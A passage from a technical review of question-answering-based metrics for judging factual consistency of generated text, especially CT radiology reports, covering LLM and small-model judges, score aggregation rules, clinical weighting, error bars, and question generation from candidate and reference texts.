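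In one case, the question was about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the replacement gold answer was "Bing Russell". The evaluated answer also named Bing Russell, but the judge reasoned that the correct answer was Shere Khan and marked that answer wrong.

On SciQ, a set of science questions, random replacements cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-4o passed only 14% of the answers that matched the replacement. Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but the version that reasons before it answers fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 barely changed, from 97.6% to 95.3%. Lee and colleagues emphasise that larger models are not reliably safer, which is true within the model families they compare, but GPT-5's results suggest that a strong enough judge can largely avoid the problem.

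Two further tests suggest that the models' beliefs cause the loss of accuracy. Accuracy hardly fell when the replacement was the judge's own mistaken answer to the question, and it fell less with plausible replacements than with random ones. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the given gold answer reduced its loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

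These figures probably overstate the problem for radiology metrics, because the random replacements were often absurd and a judge model won't have learned the size of a particular patient's nodule in training. The risk is greater when a gold answer conflicts with general medical knowledge. One published CT-FineBench pair gives the density of a patient's emphysema as "Diffusely clear ground glass". Ground glass is a haze that makes the lung look denser, whereas emphysema usually makes it look less dense. A judge that has learned this in training might reject a matching answer and accept "low density" instead. Nobody seems to have tested this on radiology reports, but a program could avoid rejecting matching answers by accepting exact matches before it calls the judge.

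### A small model as the judge

Calling a large language model for every answer takes a lot of compute, and comparing answers may not need one. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 210 million parameters to judge answers. Given the question and the gold answer, it outputs the probability that an answer is correct instead of writing text. It was trained on about a million answers from 36 language models, which a larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, had labelled right or wrong. In a sample of 3,212 annotations, human annotators agreed with 97.5% of Nemotron's labels.

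The tests covered 15 tasks. In four of them the answer comes from a given passage, which is closest to what the reader does in a factual-consistency metric. The comparison method being replaced looks for a phrase such as "Final answer:" and measures the word overlap between the text after it and the gold answer.

| Judge | HotpotQA | SQuAD 2.0 | CoQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text pattern and word overlap | 75.6 | 72.3 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
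| Qwen-3-14B | 86.3 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 89.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.6 | 81.1 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 90.8 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

The figures are percentages of agreement with Nemotron's labels, which favours the small model because it was trained on labels from Nemotron. It had also trained on other questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0. Gemma-3-12B did better on CoQA and DROP, which were new to the small model. The small model still agrees with the labels nearly as often as judges more than 50 times its size, and it takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor.

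Training it without the question lowered its average on these four tasks from 89.2% to 84.2%, which supports Bulian and colleagues' point that whether two answers are equivalent depends on the question. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues studied only English benchmarks with clearly right or wrong answers. A version for CT reports would need new training data, and a way to award half points if the metric uses them.

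### Does better comparison make a better metric?

In QAFactEval, the comparison method made a large difference when Fabbri and colleagues changed only that component in their SummaC test.

| Comparison method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 68.4 |
| F1 | 71.7 |
| LERC, original version | 71.8 |
| No comparison, only whether the article has an answer | 73.3 |
| LERC, retrained on RoBERTa-large | 77.3 |
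| LERC, retrained on a model with extra question-answering training | 77.5 |

The three weakest methods did worse than ignoring the answers, probably because they rejected too many correct paraphrases. LERC became useful only after Fabbri and colleagues rebuilt it on a model about three times as large.

Deutsch and Roth found a much weaker connection. They labelled 600 pairs of answers by hand and checked how often each method classified them correctly. They then put each method into QAEval and compared the resulting scores with human ratings. The correlations below are Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, either of single summaries or of whole systems. SummEval is a set of human-rated summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles.

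| Comparison | TAC 2008: pairs correct | TAC 2008: summaries | TAC 2008: systems | SummEval: pairs correct | SummEval: summaries | SummEval: systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.37 | 0.63 | – | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Exact match | 64.5% | 0.29 | 0.74 | 78.5% | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| F1 | 84.0% | 0.36 | 0.68 | 79.5% | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| BERTScore | 81.0% | 0.38 | 0.68 | 79.5% | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| LERC | 85.0% | 0.39 | 0.68 | 88.0% | 0.24 | 0.80 |

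Exact match was the worst method at judging answers on TAC but the best at ranking systems. On SummEval, LERC judged 88% of the pairs correctly, well ahead of the other methods. However, the version that made no comparison was statistically tied with the best method at both levels.

Deutsch and Roth attribute this to the data. If the reader makes no mistakes and the summaries contain no false statements, every answer it finds is right, so comparing answers can't reveal any errors. The SummEval summaries come close to this, with an average human consistency rating of 4.7 out of 5. On TAC, the reader makes more mistakes, so comparing its answers helps remove noise. Ranking whole systems also averages over thousands of questions, which cancels out many individual misjudgements.

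Deutsch and Roth saw the same pattern with FEQA, which checks summaries against their source articles. Summarisers of that period copied heavily, so matching answers usually used the same words. F1 classified 91% of the answer pairs correctly, slightly more than LERC, and FEQA's correlation with human ratings stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 whichever method was used to compare answers. They still recommend using LERC alongside F1, because they suspect it has benefits that don't show up on datasets this easy.

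The two studies probably differ because they measured different things. QAFactEval was meant to find false statements, while QAEval was meant to estimate how much important content a mostly truthful summary contained. CT reports are closer to the first case. A generated report can name the right finding but give the wrong side or size. The question-answering model will still find an answer to every question about that finding, so the error can be detected only by comparing the answers with the expected ones.

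## How do the judged answers become one score?

After comparing the answers, the evaluator has a verdict on every question and must combine the verdicts into one score. In the nodule example, the candidate has the right presence and location, a size of 10 mm instead of 12 mm, a contradicted margin, and null answers on the density, the effusion and the effusion's side. Published rules for combining these seven results give scores from 0.36 to 0.71, and a simple variation gives 0.25.

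### The plain mean

The simplest rule adds up the credits and divides by the number of questions. If question $i$ earns a credit $s_i$ between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Yuan and colleagues use this rule in CT-FineBench. With half a point for the size, the candidate scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/7, or 0.36. Deutsch and colleagues use the same mean in QAEval, with either exact match or word-overlap F1 as the credit. The F1 version also gives 0.36, but only because "12 mm" and "10 mm" share the word "mm". A candidate with "90 mm" would get the same half point.

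When there are $R$ references, QAEval calculates a mean for each one and then averages the means:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{i=1}^{n_r} s_{ri}$$

Averaging the mean scores for each reference gives every reference the same influence, however many questions it yields. Suppose a candidate scores 0.5 on a reference with 20 questions and 0.2 on one with 40. The average of the two means is 0.35, whereas pooling all 60 questions would give 0.30. Shi and colleagues do the same across patients in ReportQA, giving each report equal weight so that long reports don't dominate a system's average.

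An evaluator can also apply this principle within a single report by averaging the question scores for each finding, then averaging across findings. The nodule's five questions average 0.5 and the effusion's two average 0, so the candidate scores (0.5 + 0)/2, or 0.25. The score drops because the omitted effusion now has half of the weight instead of two sevenths.

### Separate scores for gaps and conflicts

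Raha and colleagues avoid a single total in the Cross-Examination Framework. Of the $n$ closed questions from the reference, let $n_{\text{IDK}}$ be the number that get "IDK" and $n_{\text{no}}$ the number that get "no". Then

$$\text{Coverage} = 100\left(1-\frac{n_{\text{IDK}}}{n}\right), \qquad \text{Conformity} = 100\left(1-\frac{n_{\text{no}}}{n}\right)$$

If the seven nodule questions were closed questions, such as "Is the nodule 12 mm in size?", the reader would answer "IDK" to three and "no" to two, on size and margin. Coverage would be 4/7, or 57%, and Conformity would be 5/7, or 71%. Both are higher than 0.36 because each counts only one kind of error. Adding the two percentages and subtracting 100 gives the percentage of questions answered "yes", which is 29%.

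*MedQPA-Gen* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single total but scores different errors differently. A question earns 2 points if both reports give the same outcome, 1 if only the reference mentions the matter, 0.5 if only the candidate mentions it, and 0 if the two conflict. The final score is the total divided by the maximum, $2n$ for $n$ questions. On the seven closed questions, the candidate gets 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 7 points out of 14, or 0.50.

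A blank page would also get 7 points, one for each omission. Compared with an omission, a correct answer adds one point and a contradiction removes one, so this candidate's two correct answers cancel its two contradictions.

### Combining two kinds of question

Shi and colleagues also test whether the candidate reports findings that the reference does not contain. ReportQA's overall score, QAScore, combines the accuracy $P$ on questions about findings in the reference with a penalty based on $F$, the share of absent findings that the candidate wrongly reports as present:

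$$N = e^{-\lambda F}, \qquad \text{QAScore} = \frac{2PN}{P+N}$$

The score uses an exponential penalty because there are many absent findings and most are easy. A candidate that invents one of fifty absent findings is still 98% accurate on them, so accuracy alone would hide a serious mistake. The constant $\lambda$ sets how fast the penalty grows.

For the nodule example, assume that the metric includes questions on ten absent findings and that the candidate wrongly reports only one of them, the enlarged heart. Assume also that $\lambda = 5$, chosen for illustration. A multiple-choice answer of 10 mm gets no half credit, so $P$ is 2/7, or 0.29. $F$ is 0.1, so $N$ is $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61, and QAScore is 0.39.

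This is slightly higher than the plain mean of 0.36, even though QAScore gives no credit for the near miss on size and penalises the invented heart condition, which the plain mean ignores. It is higher because QAScore averages a poor result with a fairly good one. Without the invention, $N$ would be 1 and QAScore would be 0.44. The level of a score means little apart from the rule that produced it.

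The score also depends on choices unrelated to the candidate. It would be 0.43 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.32 with $\lambda = 10$. If the list contained fifty absent findings instead of ten, the same invented finding would give an $F$ of 0.02 and, with $\lambda = 5$, a score of 0.43.

QAScore is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A report generator that misses most findings therefore scores low even if it never invents any, and a blank report scores 0.

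| Rule | Nodule candidate | Blank report |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, half credit for size | 0.36 | 0 |
| Mean within each finding first | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coverage | 57% | 0% |
| Conformity | 71% | 100% |
| Points for each kind of error (Liang and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| QAScore with ten absent findings, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.39 | 0 |

In ReportQA, if a finding's presence question fails, its other questions fail too. This makes no difference to the effusion here, since the question about its side already had a null answer. The rule helps when the reader takes an attribute from the wrong place, such as giving the size of a liver cyst as the size of a missing nodule. But it also magnifies the reader's mistakes. If the reader overlooked the nodule in this candidate, all five nodule questions would fail, and both $P$ and QAScore would fall to 0.

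### What an average hides

In a plain mean over all questions, a finding's weight depends on how much the radiologist wrote about it. Five of the seven questions are about the nodule, so a candidate that describes the nodule perfectly and omits the effusion scores 0.71, while one that describes the effusion perfectly and omits the nodule scores 0.29. CT-FineBench has an average of 5.2 attributes per chest finding and 3.0 per abdominal finding, and a report often describes only some of a finding's attributes.

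The length of a description is a poor guide to urgency. Suppose the reference also contained "large left pneumothorax". A large pneumothorax can need treatment within minutes, but this phrase yields only three questions, on presence, side and size. A report that missed it would lose 3 points out of 10, while one that missed the nodule would lose 5. Averaging within findings first would give the two equal weight, which is better but still undervalues the pneumothorax. It also weights single attributes very unevenly. In the original example, the side of the effusion would make up a quarter of the total score and the size of the nodule a tenth.

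Errors within a finding also count equally, however serious they are. A candidate loses one point for putting the pneumothorax on the wrong side, the same as for wrongly calling the nodule's margin smooth, although the first error could lead a doctor to put a drain into the healthy side of the chest.

Questions about the same finding also tend to fail together. A candidate that leaves out the nodule fails all five nodule questions. The seven questions are therefore closer to two tests than to seven, and a score of 0.29 could come from five unrelated mistakes or from one missing sentence.

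Publishing the counts of each kind of answer next to the score would show much of this with no extra work. The nodule candidate has two correct answers, one near miss, one contradiction and three null answers. However, counts can't rank two candidates with different kinds of error, and people usually want a score so they can rank candidates.

### Weighting by clinical importance

Most of the remedies replace the plain mean with a weighted one, in which question $i$ has a weight $w_i$:

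$$\text{Score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The difficulty is where the weights come from. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, base them on the consequences for the patient. Their metric for chest X-ray reports has a language model, GPT-5.2, compare the findings in two reports directly, without questions, but its weights would work for questions too. Using a guideline developed with heart and lung radiologists, the model gives each abnormal finding one of four weights:

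| Category | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate pleural effusion |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Extra rib in the neck |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Age-related wear of the spine |

The weight can depend on the patient. Calcium in the wall of the aorta is expected in a 75-year-old and gets no weight, but in a 25-year-old it may require action.

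A finding in both reports earns credit according to its weight $w_i$ and its attribute errors. Each attribute error that could change treatment adds 0.5 to a penalty $E_i$, and trivial ones add nothing. The total credit $C$ is a sum over all findings that appear in both reports. With $W$ as the total weight of the findings in the reference and $E_{\text{false}}$ as the total weight of the invented findings,

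$$S = \frac{C-E_{\text{false}}}{W}, \qquad \text{where} \quad C = \sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{w_i+E_i}$$

If $S$ is negative, the final score is $-A/(1+A)$, where $A = E_{\text{false}} - C$ is the excess of errors over credit. This keeps the score above −1. A score of 0 means that the candidate is worth no more than a standard normal report, which a radiologist would otherwise start from. If the reference has no findings that carry weight, a candidate with no invented findings that carry weight scores 1.

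The nodule example shows how much depends on the labels. The nodule has a weight of 0.5. The size is no problem, because for nodules of 6 mm or more CRIMSON ignores differences of up to 4 mm. Assume that the smooth margin is the only significant attribute error and that the small effusion is not actionable, with a weight of 0.25. Then $C$ is 0.5 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 0.25, and $W$ is 0.75. The mildly enlarged heart decides the rest:

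- If the model labels it expected or benign, the candidate scores 0.33.
- If the model labels it not actionable, the candidate scores 0.
- If the model labels it actionable, the candidate scores −0.20.

In this example, moving one borderline finding to a neighbouring severity category changes the sign of the score, taking the candidate from clearly useful to worse than a blank form. Raters often disagree by this much. When a radiologist and GPT-5.2 had found the same error, they gave it the same severity label in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the radiologist, and most disagreements were between neighbouring categories.

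There is some evidence that the weights help. On 50 cases from a public dataset, each with four candidate reports, Baharoon and colleagues compared CRIMSON's error counts with the number of clinically significant errors radiologists found. Weighting the errors by severity raised the rank correlation from 0.72–0.74 to 0.77–0.80. The test favours weighting somewhat, because the radiologists' count already excludes insignificant errors.

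Clinical weights also have practical drawbacks. The metric works best with the patient's age and the reason for the scan, which public datasets often lack. Baharoon and colleagues wrote the guideline for chest X-rays only, so an abdominal CT version would need new categories and thresholds. GPT-5.2's output also varies between runs, and they averaged five runs for their main comparison.

A blunter remedy is a veto that sets the score to 0 if the candidate fails any critical question. This prevents a long list of correct trivia from outweighing a missed pneumothorax, but it requires a very reliable reader. If the reader is right 95% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and a report has five critical questions, a perfect candidate would score 0 in 23% of cases.

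### Learning the weights from summaries

For news, Scialom and colleagues let human editors supply the weights indirectly. QuestEval generates questions from an article and must distinguish the important ones from the incidental. To train a model for this, Scialom and colleagues took articles with human-written summaries and labelled a question important if the summary contained an answer to it. The trained model then estimates the probability $W(q)$ that a question $q$ about a new article is important, with no need for a human summary. QuestEval's recall is

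$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_q W(q)\,\bigl(1-p_{\text{null}}(q)\bigr)}{\sum_q W(q)}$$

where $p_{\text{null}}(q)$ is the reader's probability that the candidate has no answer to $q$. The final score is the harmonic mean of this recall and a precision based on questions from the candidate.

The recall formula gives credit for any answer, right or wrong. Scialom and colleagues chose this because word overlap would not count "ACL" as a match for "Association for Computational Linguistics". With equal weights and a reader that is always certain, the nodule candidate would have a recall of 4/7, the same as its Coverage, and its wrong size and margin would earn full credit. QuestEval relies on the precision half to catch such errors.

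The learned weights made little difference overall. On SummEval, they raised the correlation with human ratings of relevance from 0.375 to 0.392 but lowered the correlation with ratings of consistency from 0.437 to 0.420. The lower correlation with consistency is unsurprising, since an error about a minor detail still makes a summary inconsistent. But the model did learn something about which questions are important. Summaries that answered more of the questions it rated important tended to have higher relevance ratings (a correlation of 0.376), while answering more of the questions it rated unimportant was almost uncorrelated with relevance (−0.057).

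These weights reflect the editorial habits behind CNN/Daily Mail, and Scialom and colleagues suggest training different weights for other purposes. In radiology, the natural equivalent would be to label a question important if the *impression*, the short conclusion at the end of a report, answers it. That would take much less work than using a clinical guideline. But the model would learn which findings radiologists usually mention in their conclusions, so it might give a rare but dangerous finding a low weight simply because the training reports seldom contain it.

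### Why averages are steadier for systems than for single texts

Deutsch and colleagues found that, on most measures, QAEval ranked whole summarisers better than any other automatic metric they tested, but on the TAC data it was no better than ROUGE at ranking individual summaries. They suspect that the number of questions explains the difference. On TAC, QAEval uses about 110 questions, drawn from four references, to score one summary, and more than 5,000 to score one summariser.

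The *standard error* estimates how far an average is likely to be from its true value because of chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that someone could have asked. If they are independent and each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score $\bar{s}$ is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}\,(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

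Suppose the true score is 0.14, close to the share of TAC questions that a candidate can answer at all. With 110 questions, the standard error is 0.033, so about 95% of measured scores would fall between 0.075 and 0.205. With 5,000 questions, the standard error is 0.005 and the range narrows to 0.13–0.15. Two summaries with true scores of 0.12 and 0.16 could easily be ranked in the wrong order using 110 questions each, but two systems with those averages almost certainly would not be using 5,000 each.

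This calculation is too optimistic because the questions are not independent. The four references describe the same events, so a candidate that lacks one fact may fail four questions. For questions that come in groups, Miller recommends a *clustered* standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group $c$:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{ic}-\bar{s})(s_{jc}-\bar{s})}$$

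If the questions in a group always succeed or fail together, each group counts as a single observation. If they are only partly correlated, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, where $m$ is the number of questions per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two questions in the same group. The table applies this formula to QAEval with invented correlations.

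| Score | Questions | SE if independent | Assumed grouping | SE with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One summary | 110 | 0.033 | Four per fact, $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.052 |
| One system | 5,000 | 0.005 | 110 per summary, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.017 |

The system's score is still about three times as precise as the summary's, but by the simple formula it would seem almost seven times as precise. Corrections of this size occur in practice. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The ratio was 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, which has only three or four questions per passage.

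Correlated questions may also explain why Raha and colleagues gained so little from using more than ten. Doubling the number of independent questions should halve the variance of a score, but the variance of Coverage fell by much less between ten questions and twenty. Part of the shortfall may be chance, but if the first ten questions a language model generates cover the main facts of a story, the next ten may well cover them again.

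Additional references help most with single texts. When Deutsch and colleagues used four references instead of one, QAEval's correlation with human ratings of individual summaries rose by 0.15, and ROUGE's rose by 0.08. QAEval's correlation for whole systems rose only from 0.85 to 0.90, presumably because averaging over many summaries had already removed most of the noise.

Many medical reports have too few questions for even these formulas to be reliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and checked how often the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, contained the true value. Even with 100 independent questions, the interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The clustered version, for questions that come in groups, was also unreliable when there were few questions.

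For right-or-wrong answers, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a Bayesian equivalent. An abdominal report in CT-FineBench has four questions on average. If a candidate fails all four, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0, as if the score were certain, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.49. For the nodule candidate, which got two of seven answers right, the Wilson interval runs from 0.08 to 0.64. This interval is probably still too narrow, because the seven questions concern only two findings.

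Comparisons between candidates can be more precise than their separate scores suggest, because all candidates for a reference are scored on the same questions. Miller recommends subtracting the two scores question by question and calculating the standard error of the differences. If two systems' scores are equally variable and correlate at 0.5, this method halves the variance of the difference compared with treating the scores as unrelated.

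Averaging removes only errors that vary from question to question. If the reader regularly misses findings that one report generator describes in an unusual style, that generator will score too low on 5,000 questions, as it does on 100. The smaller standard error will then make the wrong ranking look more certain.

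## How can the method catch statements the reference does not contain?

The enlarged heart in the nodule example does not lower the candidate's score, because none of the seven questions is about the heart. If the candidate also included a liver tumour and three broken ribs, it would still score 0.36. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend using CT-FineBench alongside a metric that measures precision.

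Questions drawn from the reference can catch a made-up detail that replaces something in the reference. Scialom and colleagues cite an article about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. Asked where the Changing of the Guard took place, a reader of one faulty summary answers "St James's Palace", which doesn't match the article. If a made-up detail is added without replacing anything in the reference, catching it requires a question about that detail.

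### Drawing the questions from the candidate

QAGS, the metric by Wang and colleagues, reverses the procedure. If $X$ is the article and $Y$ the summary, the factual consistency of $Y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q\sim p(Q\mid Y)}\Bigl[D\bigl(p(A\mid Q,X),\;p(A\mid Q,Y)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$p(Q\mid Y)$ is the distribution of questions that a model would generate about the summary. The two inner terms are the distributions of answers to $Q$ based on the article and on the summary, and $D$ measures how similar they are. The formula gives the expected similarity of the two answers, which is highest when everything in the summary is also in the article.

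No program can average over every possible question, so QAGS uses a small set of likely ones:

1. It picks ten names and noun phrases from the summary and generates ten questions for each.
2. It discards duplicates, very short questions and questions that the reader can't answer from the summary, then keeps the 20 most probable.
3. The reader answers each question twice, once from the article and once from the summary.
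4. The score is the average word-overlap F1 between the two answers.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a rugby report and a faulty summary of it:

| Question from the summary | Answer from the summary | Answer from the article |
|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Kevin Sinfield | Joel Moon |
| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | Ryan Hall | No answer |
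| How many matches did they win? | Six matches | Six matches |

The summary scores 1/3 on these three questions. The first failure is a contradiction, and the second comes from a statement the article doesn't support.

The nodule candidate yields six questions. Its presence and location answers match the reference, its size is close but not exact, and its margin conflicts. The other two questions, whether the heart is enlarged and how severely, can't be answered from the reference. With CT-FineBench's credits, the reversed score is 2.5/6, or 0.42. The candidate now loses two points for the invented heart condition but none for the missing effusion.

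This procedure also takes its questions from the candidate, so it does not penalize omissions. A candidate that contained only "There is a nodule in the right upper lobe" would get a perfect score, and so would a complete copy of the reference. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend combining QAGS with metrics that measure other qualities, including how much of the article a summary covers.

They also checked 400 questions on XSum summaries by hand. The article could not answer 8.25% of the questions, usually because the question repeated an invented fact from the summary. But the reader answered 32.5% of the questions incorrectly from the article, compared with 1.75% from the summary. Mistakes in reading the article were thus about four times as common as questions it could not answer. Today's readers are much better, but a long source still makes mistakes more likely.

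### What FEQA and Q² changed

FEQA, from the same year, treats the phrase selected from the summary as the right answer, so the question-answering model uses only the article. Durmus and colleagues trained the question generator to rearrange statements into questions, such as "Sally was born in 1958" into "When was Sally born?" This takes little paraphrasing, so they expected it to work on new subjects. In a manual check of 100 pairs, about 94% of the questions were mostly grammatical and fitted their answer. The question-answering model behaved correctly on 78%, which includes giving no answer, or one that didn't match the summary, when the summary was wrong.

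Their human annotations also suggest that the kind of failure to expect varies with the training data. Contradictions were more common in summarisers trained on CNN/DailyMail, which copy heavily and sometimes join the wrong pieces, while those trained on XSum, which rephrase far more, had more unsupported additions.

Q², by Honovich and colleagues, scores replies in conversations. A reply such as "I love coffee too, it is very acidic" mixes a personal remark with a factual claim, and no encyclopedia article can confirm the personal remark. Q² therefore drops questions that have "I" or "you" as the subject or contain "my" or "your". If no valid question remains, it runs an entailment model on the whole reply and gives 1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction and 0.5 for neutral.

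For the two dialogue systems tested, the knowledge text had no answer to 55% and 62% of the questions from inconsistent replies, but only 15% and 10% of those from consistent ones. A null answer is therefore good evidence that a reply is inconsistent, but how good depends on how common inconsistent replies are. If one question in ten came from an inconsistent reply, about two thirds of null answers would be false alarms.

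### Questioning both texts

QuestEval asks questions in both directions and combines the results into one score, which measures quality more broadly but detects false statements less well. On SummEval, the combined score had a correlation of 0.420 with human ratings of consistency, compared with 0.465 for the score from questions about the candidate text alone. That separate score is therefore more useful for finding statements the reference does not contain.

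The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are deliberately tricky, but a summary or article often just doesn't mention the subject of a question. Scialom and colleagues therefore also trained the reader on questions paired with random paragraphs. This raised the correlation with consistency ratings slightly, from 0.425 to 0.437 when all questions had equal weight.

The Cross-Examination Framework keeps the directions apart. If $m$ is the number of closed questions drawn from the candidate, and $m_{\text{IDK}}$ the number that get "IDK" from the source, then

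$$\text{Consistency} = 100\left(1-\frac{m_{\text{IDK}}}{m}\right)$$

When the reference serves as the source, the nodule candidate gets "IDK" on its two heart questions and a Consistency of 4/6, or 67%. Its wrong size and margin get a "no", which doesn't affect this score. If the reference had contained "Heart size is normal", the answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" would change from "IDK" to "no", and Consistency would rise to at least 83%, even though the candidate would then contradict the reference. Conformity would reflect the conflict only if one of the reference-derived questions was about the heart. Reporting the share of candidate-derived questions that get a "no" would reveal such contradictions using answers the method already has.

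Consistency also has little room to separate good systems. When Raha and colleagues scored news summaries, every model got more than 98.6.

### Two agents with one report each

ICARE, by Dua and colleagues, gives the radiologist's report to one agent and the generated report to another. Both agents are the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B. Each writes about 40 multiple-choice questions with four options, based only on its own report. The model then tries every question with and without the report, and ICARE keeps those it gets right only with the report. Both agents answer all the remaining questions, and the score for each set is the share on which they choose the same option:

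$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\bigl[A_{\text{ref}}(q)=A_{\text{cand}}(q)\bigr]$$

The filter removes most of the questions. The model answered about 98% of the questions correctly with the report, but it also answered 66% to 77% correctly without it. On average, 9 to 13 questions per report remained.

Dua and colleagues don't describe a "not stated" option, so an agent may have to guess when its report doesn't cover a question. A random guess among four options would agree with the other agent's answer a quarter of the time. The wording of some published questions avoids this problem. For example, the correct answer to "Is there any mention of pulmonary vascular congestion in the report?" is "no" when the report doesn't mention it. But "no" then covers both a report that rules out congestion and one that never mentions it, so the score can't separate contradictions from omissions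 or additions.

Six clinicians assessed a sample of 100 questions, with three judging each. In 246 of the 300 judgements (82%), they considered the question appropriate and answerable from a typical chest X-ray report. Clinicians also compared 154 pairs of generated reports. They often couldn't choose when the ICARE scores were close, and mostly preferred the higher-scoring report when the gap was large.

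Dua and colleagues then scored three report generators on a public set of chest X-rays. For all three, the agents agreed less often on questions from the radiologist's report than on questions from the generated one. The researchers conclude that the generators omit findings more often than they invent them. That is probably right, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because if a generator sticks to routine statements, the questions drawn from its report are also routine and easier to agree on.

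When the whole process was repeated with new questions, the average over the dataset had a standard deviation below one percentage point. Scores for single reports varied much more. More than 85% of reports had a standard deviation of at most 15 points, which Dua and colleagues present as a good result, but a swing of that size could easily reverse the order of two reports.

### Asking about findings that should be absent

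In ReportQA, Shi and colleagues check for invented findings by taking findings from their knowledge tree that the reference doesn't report as present and asking whether the candidate reports them. Every candidate for a given reference gets the same questions, so a vague report doesn't get easier ones.

Plain accuracy is misleading because most questions about absent findings are easy. If an evaluator pooled fifty of them with the seven nodule questions, the nodule candidate would get 2 + 49 right, or 89%, and a blank page would get 0 + 50, or 88%. Report generators tend to describe most things as normal, which scores almost full marks on absent findings without any skill at reading scans. QAScore therefore scores the questions about absent findings separately and penalises false positives steeply.

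A prepared list can't catch a finding that isn't on it, and ReportQA's questions about absent findings test only whether those findings are present. If the candidate called the nodule calcified and the reference didn't mention calcification, no question would test the added detail. The table shows which kinds of question can detect each error.

| Error in the candidate | Reference-derived | Candidate-derived | Absent findings |
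|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion left out | Yes | No | No |
| Smooth margin instead of irregular | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enlarged heart added | No | Yes | If it is on the list |
| "Calcified" added to the nodule | No | Yes | No |

### What a null from the reference means

When the reference doesn't answer a question derived from the candidate, and the reader hasn't made a mistake, the candidate contains a statement that the reference doesn't support. That statement may still be true. For example, the heart may really be enlarged, and the radiologist may have left this out because the enlargement was mild or already known.

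Wang and colleagues had this problem with XSum, which uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the summary and the rest of the article as the source. The opening often contains facts, such as first names, that appear nowhere else in the article. Neither QAGS nor the human annotators could reliably tell these facts from made-up details, so Wang and colleagues put the original opening back into the article before checking.

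Another approach is to check statements against more than one source. Brahman, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Grounded Keys-to-Text Generation*, evaluate machine-written descriptions of people, places and other subjects against both a Wikipedia passage and a list of facts from a database. Their metric, MAFE, uses questions derived from the description, answers each one from both sources and keeps the higher score, because a true statement need not appear in both. In radiology, an earlier report on the same patient could serve as the second source, although it can also support a statement that is no longer true. Each added source also makes it more likely that a false statement will match something by accident.

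Normal findings need a separate rule. If the candidate contains "no pneumothorax" and the reference doesn't mention pneumothorax, the reader will return a null, and the candidate loses a point for a statement that is very probably true. An evaluator can avoid this by treating an unmentioned abnormality as absent, as ReportQA in effect does. "No pneumothorax" then counts as supported and the enlarged heart as a contradiction. But a correct finding that the radiologist didn't write down also counts as false, and only someone who looks at the scan can distinguish it from a real error.

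### Does a failed question point to the wrong words?

Wang and colleagues present QAGS as easy to interpret because its questions and answers should indicate which words of a summary are wrong. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) tested that idea in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* and found that it mostly fails.

A question generated from a faulty text can contain the text's error, which Kamoi and colleagues call an *inherited error*. In one of their examples, a summary correctly mentions that someone collects matchbox labels but wrongly adds "for the past 15 years". To test the phrase "matchbox labels", the generator produces "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article mentions no such period, so a careful reader returns a null, and the metric flags "matchbox labels" even though that phrase is correct. The rugby example from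 QAGS also contains an inherited error. The question "Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time?" tests "Ryan Hall", who is the right man. But he was sent to the sin-bin (a temporary suspension), so the error is "Leeds Rhino", which is in the question.

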